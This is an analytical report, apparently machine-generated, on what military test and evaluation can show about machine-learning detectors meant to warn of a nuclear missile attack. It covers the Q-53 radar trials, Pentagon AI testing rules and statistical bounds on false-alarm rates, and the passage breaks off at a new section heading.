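# What military testing can and cannot show about machine learning meant to detect a nuclear attack

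## What does a military test establish, and what about a nuclear attack has never been observed?

Military test and evaluation means running a weapon, sensor or piece of software under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it serves its purpose. Armed forces do this because equipment that works in the manufacturer's lab may fail in bad weather, with a tired crew, or against an enemy trying to defeat it. How far a result can be trusted depends largely on how closely the test resembled real use.

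A nuclear-armed state uses an early-warning network of satellites, radars, computers and staff to watch for incoming missiles, so that its leaders hear of an attack before it lands. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer, could take over parts of that work. This report is about warning detectors, which are programs that read the network's sensor data and report whether an attack is under way. They are hard to test because no early-warning network has ever observed a nuclear attack, so nobody can try a detector under the conditions it is meant for.

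### What each kind of test contributes

The US military divides testing by purpose. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines three types. Developmental testing, by contractors and the government, provides feedback on a design before production begins. In operational testing, the government checks whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing checks whether a system equipped for combat withstands attack (survivability) or, if it is a weapon, whether it does the damage it should (lethality).

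The US Army's AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, radar illustrates the differences. It is mounted on a truck and tracks incoming mortar rounds, shells and rockets to calculate where they came from and where they will land. Like a nuclear warning system, it has to detect something in flight, identify it and alert people, though it works on a smaller scale and is not used for nuclear warning.

Civilian crews ran the Q-53 radar for 1,033 hours of developmental testing in the winter of 2013–14, according to *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System*, a summary by the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Soldiers ran it that spring in the operational test, which had four 72-hour scenarios. The Army allowed one false target per 12 hours, but the radar averaged 7, 20 or 32, depending on the search mode.

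The Army postponed full production, changed the software and tested the radar again in June 2015. DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* records that two of the three modes met the limit this time, but the short-range mode still produced 6.6 false targets per 12 hours. Developmental testing had also found a fault in how the software used terrain data, which let some projectiles pass beneath the beams. The fix was not ready for the operational test, and the fault affected 18 of the 188 fire missions. Developmental testers normally look for faults and trace their causes, while operational testers find out how much trouble the remaining faults cause for a crew.

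The most instructive result came from volleys, in which several weapons fire together. The Army required the radar to detect 85 per cent of projectiles fired one at a time, and the radar met that figure or came close. The Army had no requirement for volleys, but DOT&E tested them because real artillery units fire that way, and the radar did badly against mortar volleys. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) suggests that the radar may mistake closely spaced rounds for a single larger object, such as an aircraft, and therefore raise no alert. The Army then drafted a volley requirement, but it covered only projectiles more than two seconds apart, and half of the mortar volley fire in the test had come faster than that.

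Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system was built to its specification, from validation, which checks that it does its job in actual use. The Q-53 more or less passed verification on single shots, but the volleys exposed a failure of validation. Checking the system against the written requirement would not have found that failure, because the requirement left volleys out.

Pentagon policy uses "verification" and "validation" more narrowly. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction now in force, applies both terms to models and simulations. Verification means establishing that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications, and validation means establishing how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. Accreditation follows, when an official certifies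 that the results are acceptable for a particular use. A simulation might have filled gaps in the Q-53 test, where the range could not accommodate rocket volleys and 240 mm rockets were unavailable. A simulated rocket volley would have needed all three steps before its results could count, and accreditation for that purpose would not have covered other uses, such as simulating jamming.

In the legal sense, live-fire testing of a radar means shooting at it. The 2015 trial was operational testing, even though gun crews fired 1,542 real projectiles, because the projectiles were there for the radar to detect. DAU's *Operational Testing*, a guide for Pentagon acquisition staff, describes a full live-fire test of survivability as one in which munitions likely to be met in combat are used against a complete system with its flammables and explosives on board. Such a trial could show whether a warning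 radar keeps working after a hit, but not whether the software behind the radar recognises an attack.

Test results also stop applying when the system changes. By 2021 the Army had an extended-range Q-53 that did better in developmental tests, but DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* did not rate it as operationally effective or ineffective because the operational test had not happened yet. Outsiders may find it harder to follow such cases from now on. In August 2026 Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* reported that the test office had taken its public reports off its open website. A defence official said this was because adversaries could use AI tools to assemble profiles of American vulnerabilities from them.

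### How a warning network works

A ballistic missile takes about eight to 35 minutes to reach its target, depending on its trajectory. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019), a commentary by a public-policy scholar, describes what the American early-warning network does in that time. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust within seconds of launch and follow the missile while its engines burn. When the missile rises above the horizon, forward-based radars track it independently. Software sorts and combines these signals at each stage. Staff at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace command, then assess the data alongside intelligence about the political situation and pass their assessment up the chain of command to the president.

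Using two kinds of sensor, which the military calls dual phenomenology, guards against a fault in either. Sunlight glinting off cloud might cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite but should leave no track on a radar.

A learned model could sit at several points in this chain, and the choice matters a great deal for testing:

- At the satellite, it could separate rocket plumes from fires, glints and other sources of heat.
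- At the radar, it could sort warheads from decoys, debris and satellites.
- Where the data streams meet, it could estimate how many missiles are in flight and where they are going, and report an attack.
- Beside the human assessors, it could offer a second opinion.

Sankaran argues for the last of these. He wants an algorithm that could show frightened officials that an alert is false, and he suggests training it on past false alerts and system failures. Because that training set contains no true alerts, a model could learn from it what past false alerts had in common, but not which of those features a real attack would share.

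### Counting the errors

A detector can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. A missed attack is a real attack that the detector fails to report or reports as something else. For example, a radar that classified a mortar volley as an aircraft would have missed the attack, even though it detected something.

Recall and precision summarise such errors. Recall is the share of real positive cases that the detector identifies, and precision is the share of its positive reports that are correct. The table gives invented figures for a detector with the modest task of telling missile launches from other sources of heat.

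| | Reports a launch | Reports no launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch took place | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No launch took place | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Total | 135 | 9,965 | 10,100 |

Recall is 95/100, or 95 per cent. Precision is 95/135, or about 70 per cent. The detector raises a false alarm on only 0.4 per cent of harmless events, but harmless events are so common that about three in ten of its reports are wrong. Overall accuracy is 99.6 per cent, only slightly higher than the 99.0 per cent that a detector would score if it never reported anything.

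A single ratio can make a system look better than it is. In 2015 the Q-53 radar labelled every single-fired mortar round as a mortar, which is perfect recall for that class. But it labelled any projectile a mortar unless it had information indicating otherwise. It often mislabelled rockets and artillery shells as mortars, so an officer could not rely on a "mortar" label.

If the table's top row were relabelled from "launch took place" to "nuclear attack took place" and filled from the records of any real warning network, every cell in it would be zero. Recall would be 0/0, which is undefined. Neither a critic who says the detector would miss an attack nor a vendor who says it would catch one has data to support the claim. The row beneath has plenty of data, because years of operation supply many occasions on which there was no attack, including some on which networks wrongly reported one.

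### Five judgements inside one warning

A warning of nuclear attack combines five claims: that a launch occurred, that it threatens defended territory, that it is part of a large raid, that it is nuclear, and that it is deliberate. The lack of observed cases does not apply equally to all five.

| Judgement | What a network can go on | Real instances |
|---|---|---|
| A launch occurred | Exhaust heat, then a radar track | Very many: missile tests, space launches, wartime firings |
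| It threatens defended territory | Trajectory and predicted impact point | Many trajectories with known end points; no intercontinental missile fired at an enemy |
| It is part of a large raid | Number, timing and spread of launches | Conventional salvos, mostly at shorter range; no nuclear raid |
| It is nuclear | Missile type, launch site, intelligence | A few early test firings with live warheads; none in an attack |
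| It is deliberate | Political context, size and pattern of the launches | Deliberate conventional attacks and some accidental firings; no nuclear missile attack |

The first two rows rely mostly on sensor measurements, and a tester can compare the detector's answers on them with what actually happened. The lower rows rely on inference. Infrared satellites and tracking radars do not measure what a warhead contains. The United States in 1962 and China in 1966 each tested a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead, but both tests came before infrared warning satellites entered regular service, and neither was an attack.

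The raid judgement rests on assumptions about how an enemy would behave. When Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alert partly because, as he later put it, people do not start a war with only five missiles. He was right that the alert was false, but he had no real attack to compare it with, so his rule came from reasoning about what an attack ought to look like. Anyone who programs such a rule, or builds a training set to teach it, would have to rely on the same kind of reasoning.

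No warning network observed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so they provide no record of how such a network performs in a nuclear attack. Aircraft dropped those bombs in 1945, and the United States began developing SAGE, its first big computer network for spotting Soviet bombers, only in the early 1950s.

One might still hope to test the judgements separately and multiply the results. Let $A$ stand for a real attack and $J_k$ for the network getting judgement $k$ right. Then

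$$P(J_1,\dots,J_5 \mid A) = P(J_1 \mid A)\,P(J_2 \mid J_1, A)\cdots P(J_5 \mid J_1,\dots,J_4, A).$$

Five factors of 95 per cent each would give about 77 per cent, which is already uncomfortably low. A more serious problem is that $A$ appears in every factor, including the first. We can use test launches to estimate how often the network notices a launch on a quiet day, but the formula requires the rate during an attack, when hundreds of other launches are under way and an enemy may be interfering with the satellites. The corresponding rates for the Q-53, for detecting a mortar round fired alone and one fired in a volley, turned out to be very different.

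### Never observed, rare, and partly observed

A never-observed event is one that the system's sensors have never recorded, in this case a nuclear missile raid. Calling such an event rare is misleading, because rare events have occurred and can be counted. The Q-53, for example, had eight system aborts in 500 hours of operational testing, from which DOT&E estimated an average of 62.5 hours between aborts, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 38 to 107 hours. That interval is wide, but more hours of testing would narrow it. Further years of peace would not narrow an estimate of how often the system misses attacks, because they add only non-attacks to the record.

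A large salvo of conventional missiles reproduces some of what a detector would see in a nuclear attack, including real missile plumes and many tracks crowded together at once. It usually lacks the intercontinental range, the nuclear warheads, and whatever an attacker would do first to blind the warning network. Data from such a salvo can directly test some of a detector's tasks, but the rest require an argument that the missing features would not change the result.

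Every event is unprecedented if described finely enough, since no two launches share the same weather, yet testers still generalise. The question is whether the differences alter what the sensors receive or how the software processes it. Testers can sample different weather. With the mortar volleys, the difference was a couple of seconds' spacing between rounds. That hardly looks like a new kind of event on paper, but DOT&E found that it mattered when it fired them.

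## What do US rules require, and do they cover a warning detector?

The Q-53 radar did badly against mortar volleys but broke no rule, because the Army's requirements did not cover volleys. Two Pentagon documents largely determine what testers would have to look for in a warning detector. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human help, and it appears not to cover a detector that only gives warning. Manual 5000.101 governs operational testing of military systems that contain AI, so it does cover such a detector, but it has little guidance on testing for an event that nobody has ever recorded.

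### Which version of the directive applies

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced the original text with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in defence and intelligence. The memorandum requires the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

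It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) criticised the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for Congress, lists January 2023 as the latest revision, but there may be a later one. If the Pentagon has issued a new directive, it replaces the 2023 text.

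NSPM-11 applies to a warning detector whether or not the new directive does, because its policy covers all AI that national security agencies adopt. Such AI must be reliable and robust, and the White House definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum sets no figures, but it orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing and validating national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Those methods could affect a detector more than the new directive does.

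### What the directive requires of a weapon

The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to go through rigorous verification and validation, then realistic developmental and operational testing. These must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic operational environments. The directive assumes that enemies will change their methods to defeat the weapon, but only through "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

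In the 2012 version, the wording was that the same measures would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. No test programme can ensure that, so the newer phrase, "sufficient confidence", is more accurate, but the directive neither defines it nor attaches an error rate to it. Testers working from the directive alone have no figure to measure against, such as the Q-53's limit of one false target per 12 hours, until someone sets one for the weapon they are testing.

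Most of the other edits were small. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. One edit broadened the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, covered only force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 definition does not require damage, so a shot at the wrong target counts even if it misses.

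Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive covers testing, and it applies regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check that the software can withstand cyber attack. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. After the first operational test, the service that owns the weapon keeps monitoring it and retests it when changes to its design or operating environment require it.

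Much of this depends on correcting mistakes found in service. If a drone keeps confusing buses with trucks, its operators will find out, and engineers can retrain the software. The same should work for many of a warning detector's false alarms. It would not work for missed attacks, because the first one found in service would be a real nuclear attack, and a correction would come too late.

The directive also puts more emphasis on weapons that fire when they should not than on weapons that fail to fire. Its definition of failure covers any inability to perform as intended, which would include missing an attack. But the glossary explains "minimizing" failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives.

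Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that adequate test plans exist. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must verify that testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Both reviews tie the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could start a war should face much harder tests than one that could destroy the wrong truck.

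The exemptions from senior review are fairly broad. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are also exempt. All of these must still meet the testing requirements in Section 3. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover Section 3.

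Officials disclose little about how they apply these standards, so there is no public record of how much evidence they have accepted as sufficient. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming" about its use of the directive.

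### Where a detector falls

The 2023 directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", an exclusion that the 2012 version did not spell out. On a plain reading, this excludes a program that reads satellite and radar data and warns an officer of incoming missiles, because the program does not attack anything. The same reading excludes the adviser that Sankaran proposed for exposing false alerts. The directive separately excludes unarmed platforms, which would include the satellites themselves.

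Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew a similar line in a September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy of the guidance.

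The plain reading is harder to defend when a weapon uses the detector's output. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system as one or more weapons and the related equipment they need for self-sufficiency. If an interceptor missile cannot find its target without the detector, the detector is arguably part of that equipment. American warning satellites already supply data both to missile defences and to the officers who assess an attack, so the same software could serve both.

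If the detector feeds a battery of interceptors and an operator chooses which incoming missiles to shoot at, the detector and interceptors together are a semi-autonomous weapon, because the Department of Defense definition includes weapons whose software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets. Section 3 applies to it, but the senior reviews do not.

If the software chooses which missiles to shoot down and fires while an operator watches and can stop it, the need for senior review depends on what the battery defends. The exemption for supervised weapons covers "local defense" of installations with people in them, which fits a battery beside an air base. The defence of a whole continent is hard to call local, so a national system of this kind would probably need both senior reviews. Without a supervising operator, either system would need both.

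If Section 3 covered the detector, testers would have to show that it works in realistic conditions. They could not create those conditions, because a test range can stage an attack on an air base by a few short-range missiles but not a large nuclear raid.

The directive probably does not apply to a detector that warns a president, who then decides whether to launch nuclear missiles, because the software neither selects a target nor fires at one. If so, the directive places fewer requirements on a detector whose error could help start a nuclear war than on one whose error could waste an interceptor.

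If the detector's report launched the missiles automatically, the detector and missiles together would clearly be a weapon system, but which kind is less certain. Planners would have chosen the targets long before, and the software would decide only when to fire. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may automate the "timing of when to fire", provided an operator keeps control over which targets are selected. A lawyer could therefore argue that an automatic retaliation system needs no senior review.

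That argument looks weak. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and putting a missile silo on a contingency list is not obviously a decision to engage it. The directive also requires weapons to allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and such a system would allow none at the moment of launch. Separate US policy on human control of nuclear use is meant to prevent this arrangement, so the example is a hypothetical test of the directive's wording.

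| What happens to the detector's report | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Does it require senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers read it | Apparently not | No |
| An operator uses it to choose targets for interceptors | Yes, if the detector counts as part of the weapon | No |
| Interceptors fire on it under supervision to defend a base | Yes | No |
| Interceptors fire on it under supervision to defend a country | Yes | Probably |
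| A president uses it in deciding whether to launch | Probably not | No |
| It launches nuclear missiles at pre-planned targets | Yes | Arguable, but the case for review is stronger |

For conventional weapons, official thinking is closer to letting software start an action. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

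*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition of a weapon system, under which software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as one in its own right. That would settle the interceptor cases, but it would probably exclude a detector that only reports to officers, because such a detector doesn't select targets. The Pentagon could go further and treat any program that combines sensor data as the first step in a strike, but it would then have to apply weapons rules to a great deal of ordinary surveillance software.

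### What the testing manual adds

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of "AI-enabled" systems. The term covers any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI, so the manual applies whether or not a detector is a weapon. It expressly includes missile defence, which the Pentagon develops outside its standard acquisition system.

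NSPM-11 does not mention the manual, but it orders the Pentagon to make all its relevant policies consistent with the memorandum. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since amended or replaced the manual.

Whether the manual applies depends more on the type of AI than on the type of system. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots. The Pentagon intends to add both when suitable test procedures mature.

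A program that labels heat sources as missiles or fires would therefore be covered, but a chatbot that reads the same data and drafts an assessment for an officer would not. This gap could matter soon. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in June 2026 that the department was building a network of AI agents to get information to commanders faster, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Products sold as AI agents usually run on generative models, as such a chatbot would.

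For the systems it does cover, the manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers train the model on it |
| Validation | Drawn from the same population as the training data | Developers check progress and adjust settings |
| Test | May come from that population too | Developers and testers measure the finished model |
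| Independent test | Real, synthetic or both, with no example from the other sets | Testers judge operational performance, and developers never see it |

Synthetic data are examples made by a computer instead of recorded by a sensor. A "validation" dataset, despite its name, helps developers build the model, and good results on it do not show that the system works in the field.

Independent test data must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, to show how well the model performs when conditions change. For a program that recognises rocket plumes, testers could use recordings of launches that the developers had never seen. For one that detects a nuclear attack, testers would have to simulate every positive example in all four datasets or take it from another event, such as a missile test.

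The rule on independence is much weaker when the training and test data are both simulated. It forbids the independent test set from sharing any example with the other sets, but two runs of one simulator with different random settings would satisfy it. If that simulator spaces the incoming warheads wrongly, the detector will learn the wrong spacing and still score well, because the test contains the same mistake. Test plans must describe how the training and test data relate, including differences in where they came from, so an alert reviewer could catch the problem, but the Department of Defense manual does not require a second simulator.

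The manual also calls for the independent set to draw on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. Planners base these scenarios on what they expect an enemy to do. Like Petrov's rule about five missiles, the scenarios may be correct, but nobody has checked them against a real attack.

The manual requires a test strategy to include simulation for what it calls "infrequent and dangerous conditions". This makes sense for a sandstorm at a radar site, which is infrequent, because engineers can compare the simulated storm with recordings of real ones. They have no recording of a nuclear raid, so the officials who accredit the simulation would need some other reason to believe it.

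### What recall means without a real attack

Test strategies must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. The manual uses the standard definition of recall, which for a warning detector is the share of attacks it detects. Recall is therefore undefined when the data contain no attacks. The manual does not address this case, but it allows synthetic test data, so testers could calculate recall using synthetic attacks.

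Suppose a simulator generates 10,000 attacks and the detector reports 9,900 of them. Recall is 99 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 98.8 to 99.2 per cent. That looks very precise. But the interval is narrow only because the simulator ran so many times, and 100,000 runs with the same success rate would narrow it further without adding any information about real attacks. The quantity of interest is

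$$R_{\text{real}} = R_{\text{sim}} - \Delta,$$

where $R_{\text{sim}}$ is recall on simulated attacks and $\Delta$ is however much performance drops on a real one. To claim 90 per cent recall in a real attack, a tester who measured 99 per cent in simulation must show that $\Delta$ is no more than nine percentage points. None of the four datasets measures $\Delta$. The Q-53's trouble with volleys is a reason not to assume that it is small.

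Combining real and simulated cases in one score can hide poor performance on nuclear raids. Imagine a test with 900 recorded missile launches, of which the detector reports 890, and 100 simulated nuclear raids, of which it reports 60. If both count as positive cases, recall is 950 out of 1,000, or 95 per cent, even though recall on the raids is only 60 per cent. The manual requires test plans to identify which data are real and which are synthetic, so testers can and should report the two results separately.

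The manual also suggests two ways to judge whether a test was adequate. One is to measure how much the test data differ from the training data, which testers can do because they have both. The other is to measure how closely the test data represent the actual operational environment, which is impossible when that environment is a nuclear attack.

At least one technique in the manual is useful without data from real attacks. In differential testing, engineers give the same input to several similar programs and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. If two detectors disagree about whether a set of sensor readings shows an attack, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, particularly if both learned from the same simulator. The manual's adversarial tests, in which testers try to fool the model or corrupt its data, can also uncover such faults.

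### Who does the testing

Much of this depends on reviewers who have the time and independence to question a test plan. DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programmes and for others on its oversight list, as well as any exceptions to the manual for systems on that list.

In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law. The Pentagon expected the change to speed up weapons delivery and save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

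The cut did not change the office's legal duties. It is hard to judge from outside whether the smaller staff can carry them out, but a warning detector would need unusually close review. For example, reviewers would need the expertise and time to notice if the training and test data came from the same simulator.

The Pentagon is also short of people to advise on its AI guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division, which is separate from DOT&E and helps staff learn the guidelines, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The article also describes a GAO review of ten military AI projects, in which officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The review is only a rough guide to the Pentagon's other AI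 projects, because there are more than 300 in total and some of the ten were at an early stage.

The Pentagon is reorganising how it tests drones and other unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon office that manages unmanned systems is responsible for developmental testing, and a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with its own operational test authority, but the bill is not yet law.

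The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want results in the field to decide what the Pentagon buys. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their October letter: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They added that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper, but they did not specify in the letter when operational testing would begin. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a later memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work.

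This is a sensible way to buy drones, because a unit can lose dozens of them in an exercise, work out why, and send the manufacturer a list of changes. The weak point is independence, since a task force responsible for deploying a weapon has a reason to want it to pass. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 partly because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons.

Project Agincourt probably would not cover a warning detector, which is neither a drone nor a weapon. The Pentagon also could not test a detector in the same way. Officers could use it in exercises for years, but they could not judge its combat performance unless a nuclear attack took place. Peacetime use would produce a record of how often it raises false alarms.

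## How far can testing bound the rate of false alarms?

Officers who run a warning detector in peacetime can measure its false alarms directly, because every attack it reports is a false one.

The American network was already producing such data in the 1970s. After two false alerts in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gave how often officers had conferred about something the network had shown them.

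| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers hold the display conferences. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would bring in the president. The four threat assessment conferences each had a different cause: a radar that mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, simulated attack data, a Soviet training launch with an unusual projected path, and a faulty chip. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, records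 that the alert stayed below that level.

Four false alarms in 18 months is a rate of about 2.7 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 6.8. The estimate is rough, but it comes from an operational network. It also depends on what counts as an alarm. If every possible threat that made duty officers confer counts, there were 78 in 1979. Anyone who sets a false-alarm limit for a detector has to say which level of alarm it covers.

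### What a quiet record is worth

A detector good enough to adopt should raise far fewer false alarms than that, and a tester may see none at all. Zero observed failures does not mean a failure rate of zero, but it does put a limit on the rate. Let $p$ be the probability of failure in each of $n$ independent trials. The probability of no failures is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this 5 per cent:

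$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If $p$ were any higher, a clean run of $n$ trials would happen less than one time in twenty. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this kind of test as well established and typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering. An engineer who wants 90 per cent confidence that a part works at least 90 per cent of the time needs only 22 successful runs.

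For a detector that runs continuously, the same argument applies to time. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, the probability of having none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the upper limit on $\lambda$ is $3/T$. Ten years without a false alarm would establish only that the rate is below about one every three years. Establishing that it is below one a century would take 300 years without a false alarm, or about 474 years if one occurred during the test.

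Counting smaller units of time does not lower the limit on false alarms per year. If a detector had correctly dismissed all 1,622 events behind the display conferences of 1979, the limit would be 3/1,622, or about 0.18 per cent per event. At 1,622 events a year, that still allows three false alarms a year, the same limit that one year without a false alarm gives.

Testers can save calendar time by replaying old sensor recordings. Thirty years of recordings might take a few weeks to process. If the detector raised no false alarms, the test would bound the false alarm rate at one a decade, provided that the developers had not trained the model on those recordings. A faster computer would finish sooner but would not tighten the bound. Running ten copies of the detector would not tighten it either, since identical programs give the same answers on the same data.

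### When the software or the years change

The 300-year figure assumes that the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failure. After a false alert on 3 June 1980, NORAD changed its software to recognise a repeat of the error. When a similar error occurred three days later, the changed software did not immediately identify it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter.

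Retraining a learned model may alter all of its parameters, so new examples of forest fires could change how it responds to sunlight on clouds. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every disagreement. If the two never disagree over 30 years of recordings, the old version's results for those years also apply to the new one, but any results from conditions missing from the recordings do not.

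The figure also depends on the false alarm rate staying about the same from year to year. A detector might raise a false alarm once in 200 calm years, but have an even chance of raising one in a year of crisis, when exercises, jamming and missile tests are more common. Thirty calm years would probably pass without a false alarm and would provide no evidence about the crisis rate. If one year in twenty is a crisis year, the detector would average about three false alarms a century, with more than 80 per cent of them during crises, when they are most dangerous.

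Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They were writing about ordinary software, but the same problem applies to a machine learning detector. To put an upper limit on its false alarm rate in crisis years, testers need observations from crisis years, and there have been few of them.

### Why more testing does not solve it

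In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long such testing would take for software with the strictest reliability requirements. Their example was a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. One copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to fail, and testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce the wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

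Developers could also try to estimate a program's failure rate by finding and fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. The trend suggested that the program would meet its target failure rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

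Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing in failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and developers remove them, so the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

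Their main result concerns software that has never failed. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ years without failure should give the following probability to a further $t$ years without one:

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 30 quiet years, there is an even chance of another 30, and only a 23 per cent chance of another 100.

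A target of one false alarm a century, or about one per million hours, is less strict than NASA's, and Butler and Finelli would class it as moderate reliability. It is still hard to test because a country has only one warning network. Makers of telephone switches or aircraft can add up the hours of thousands of copies working in different places, but a single national network has to run for a century to accumulate about a million hours.

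*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Adding evidence from before the test

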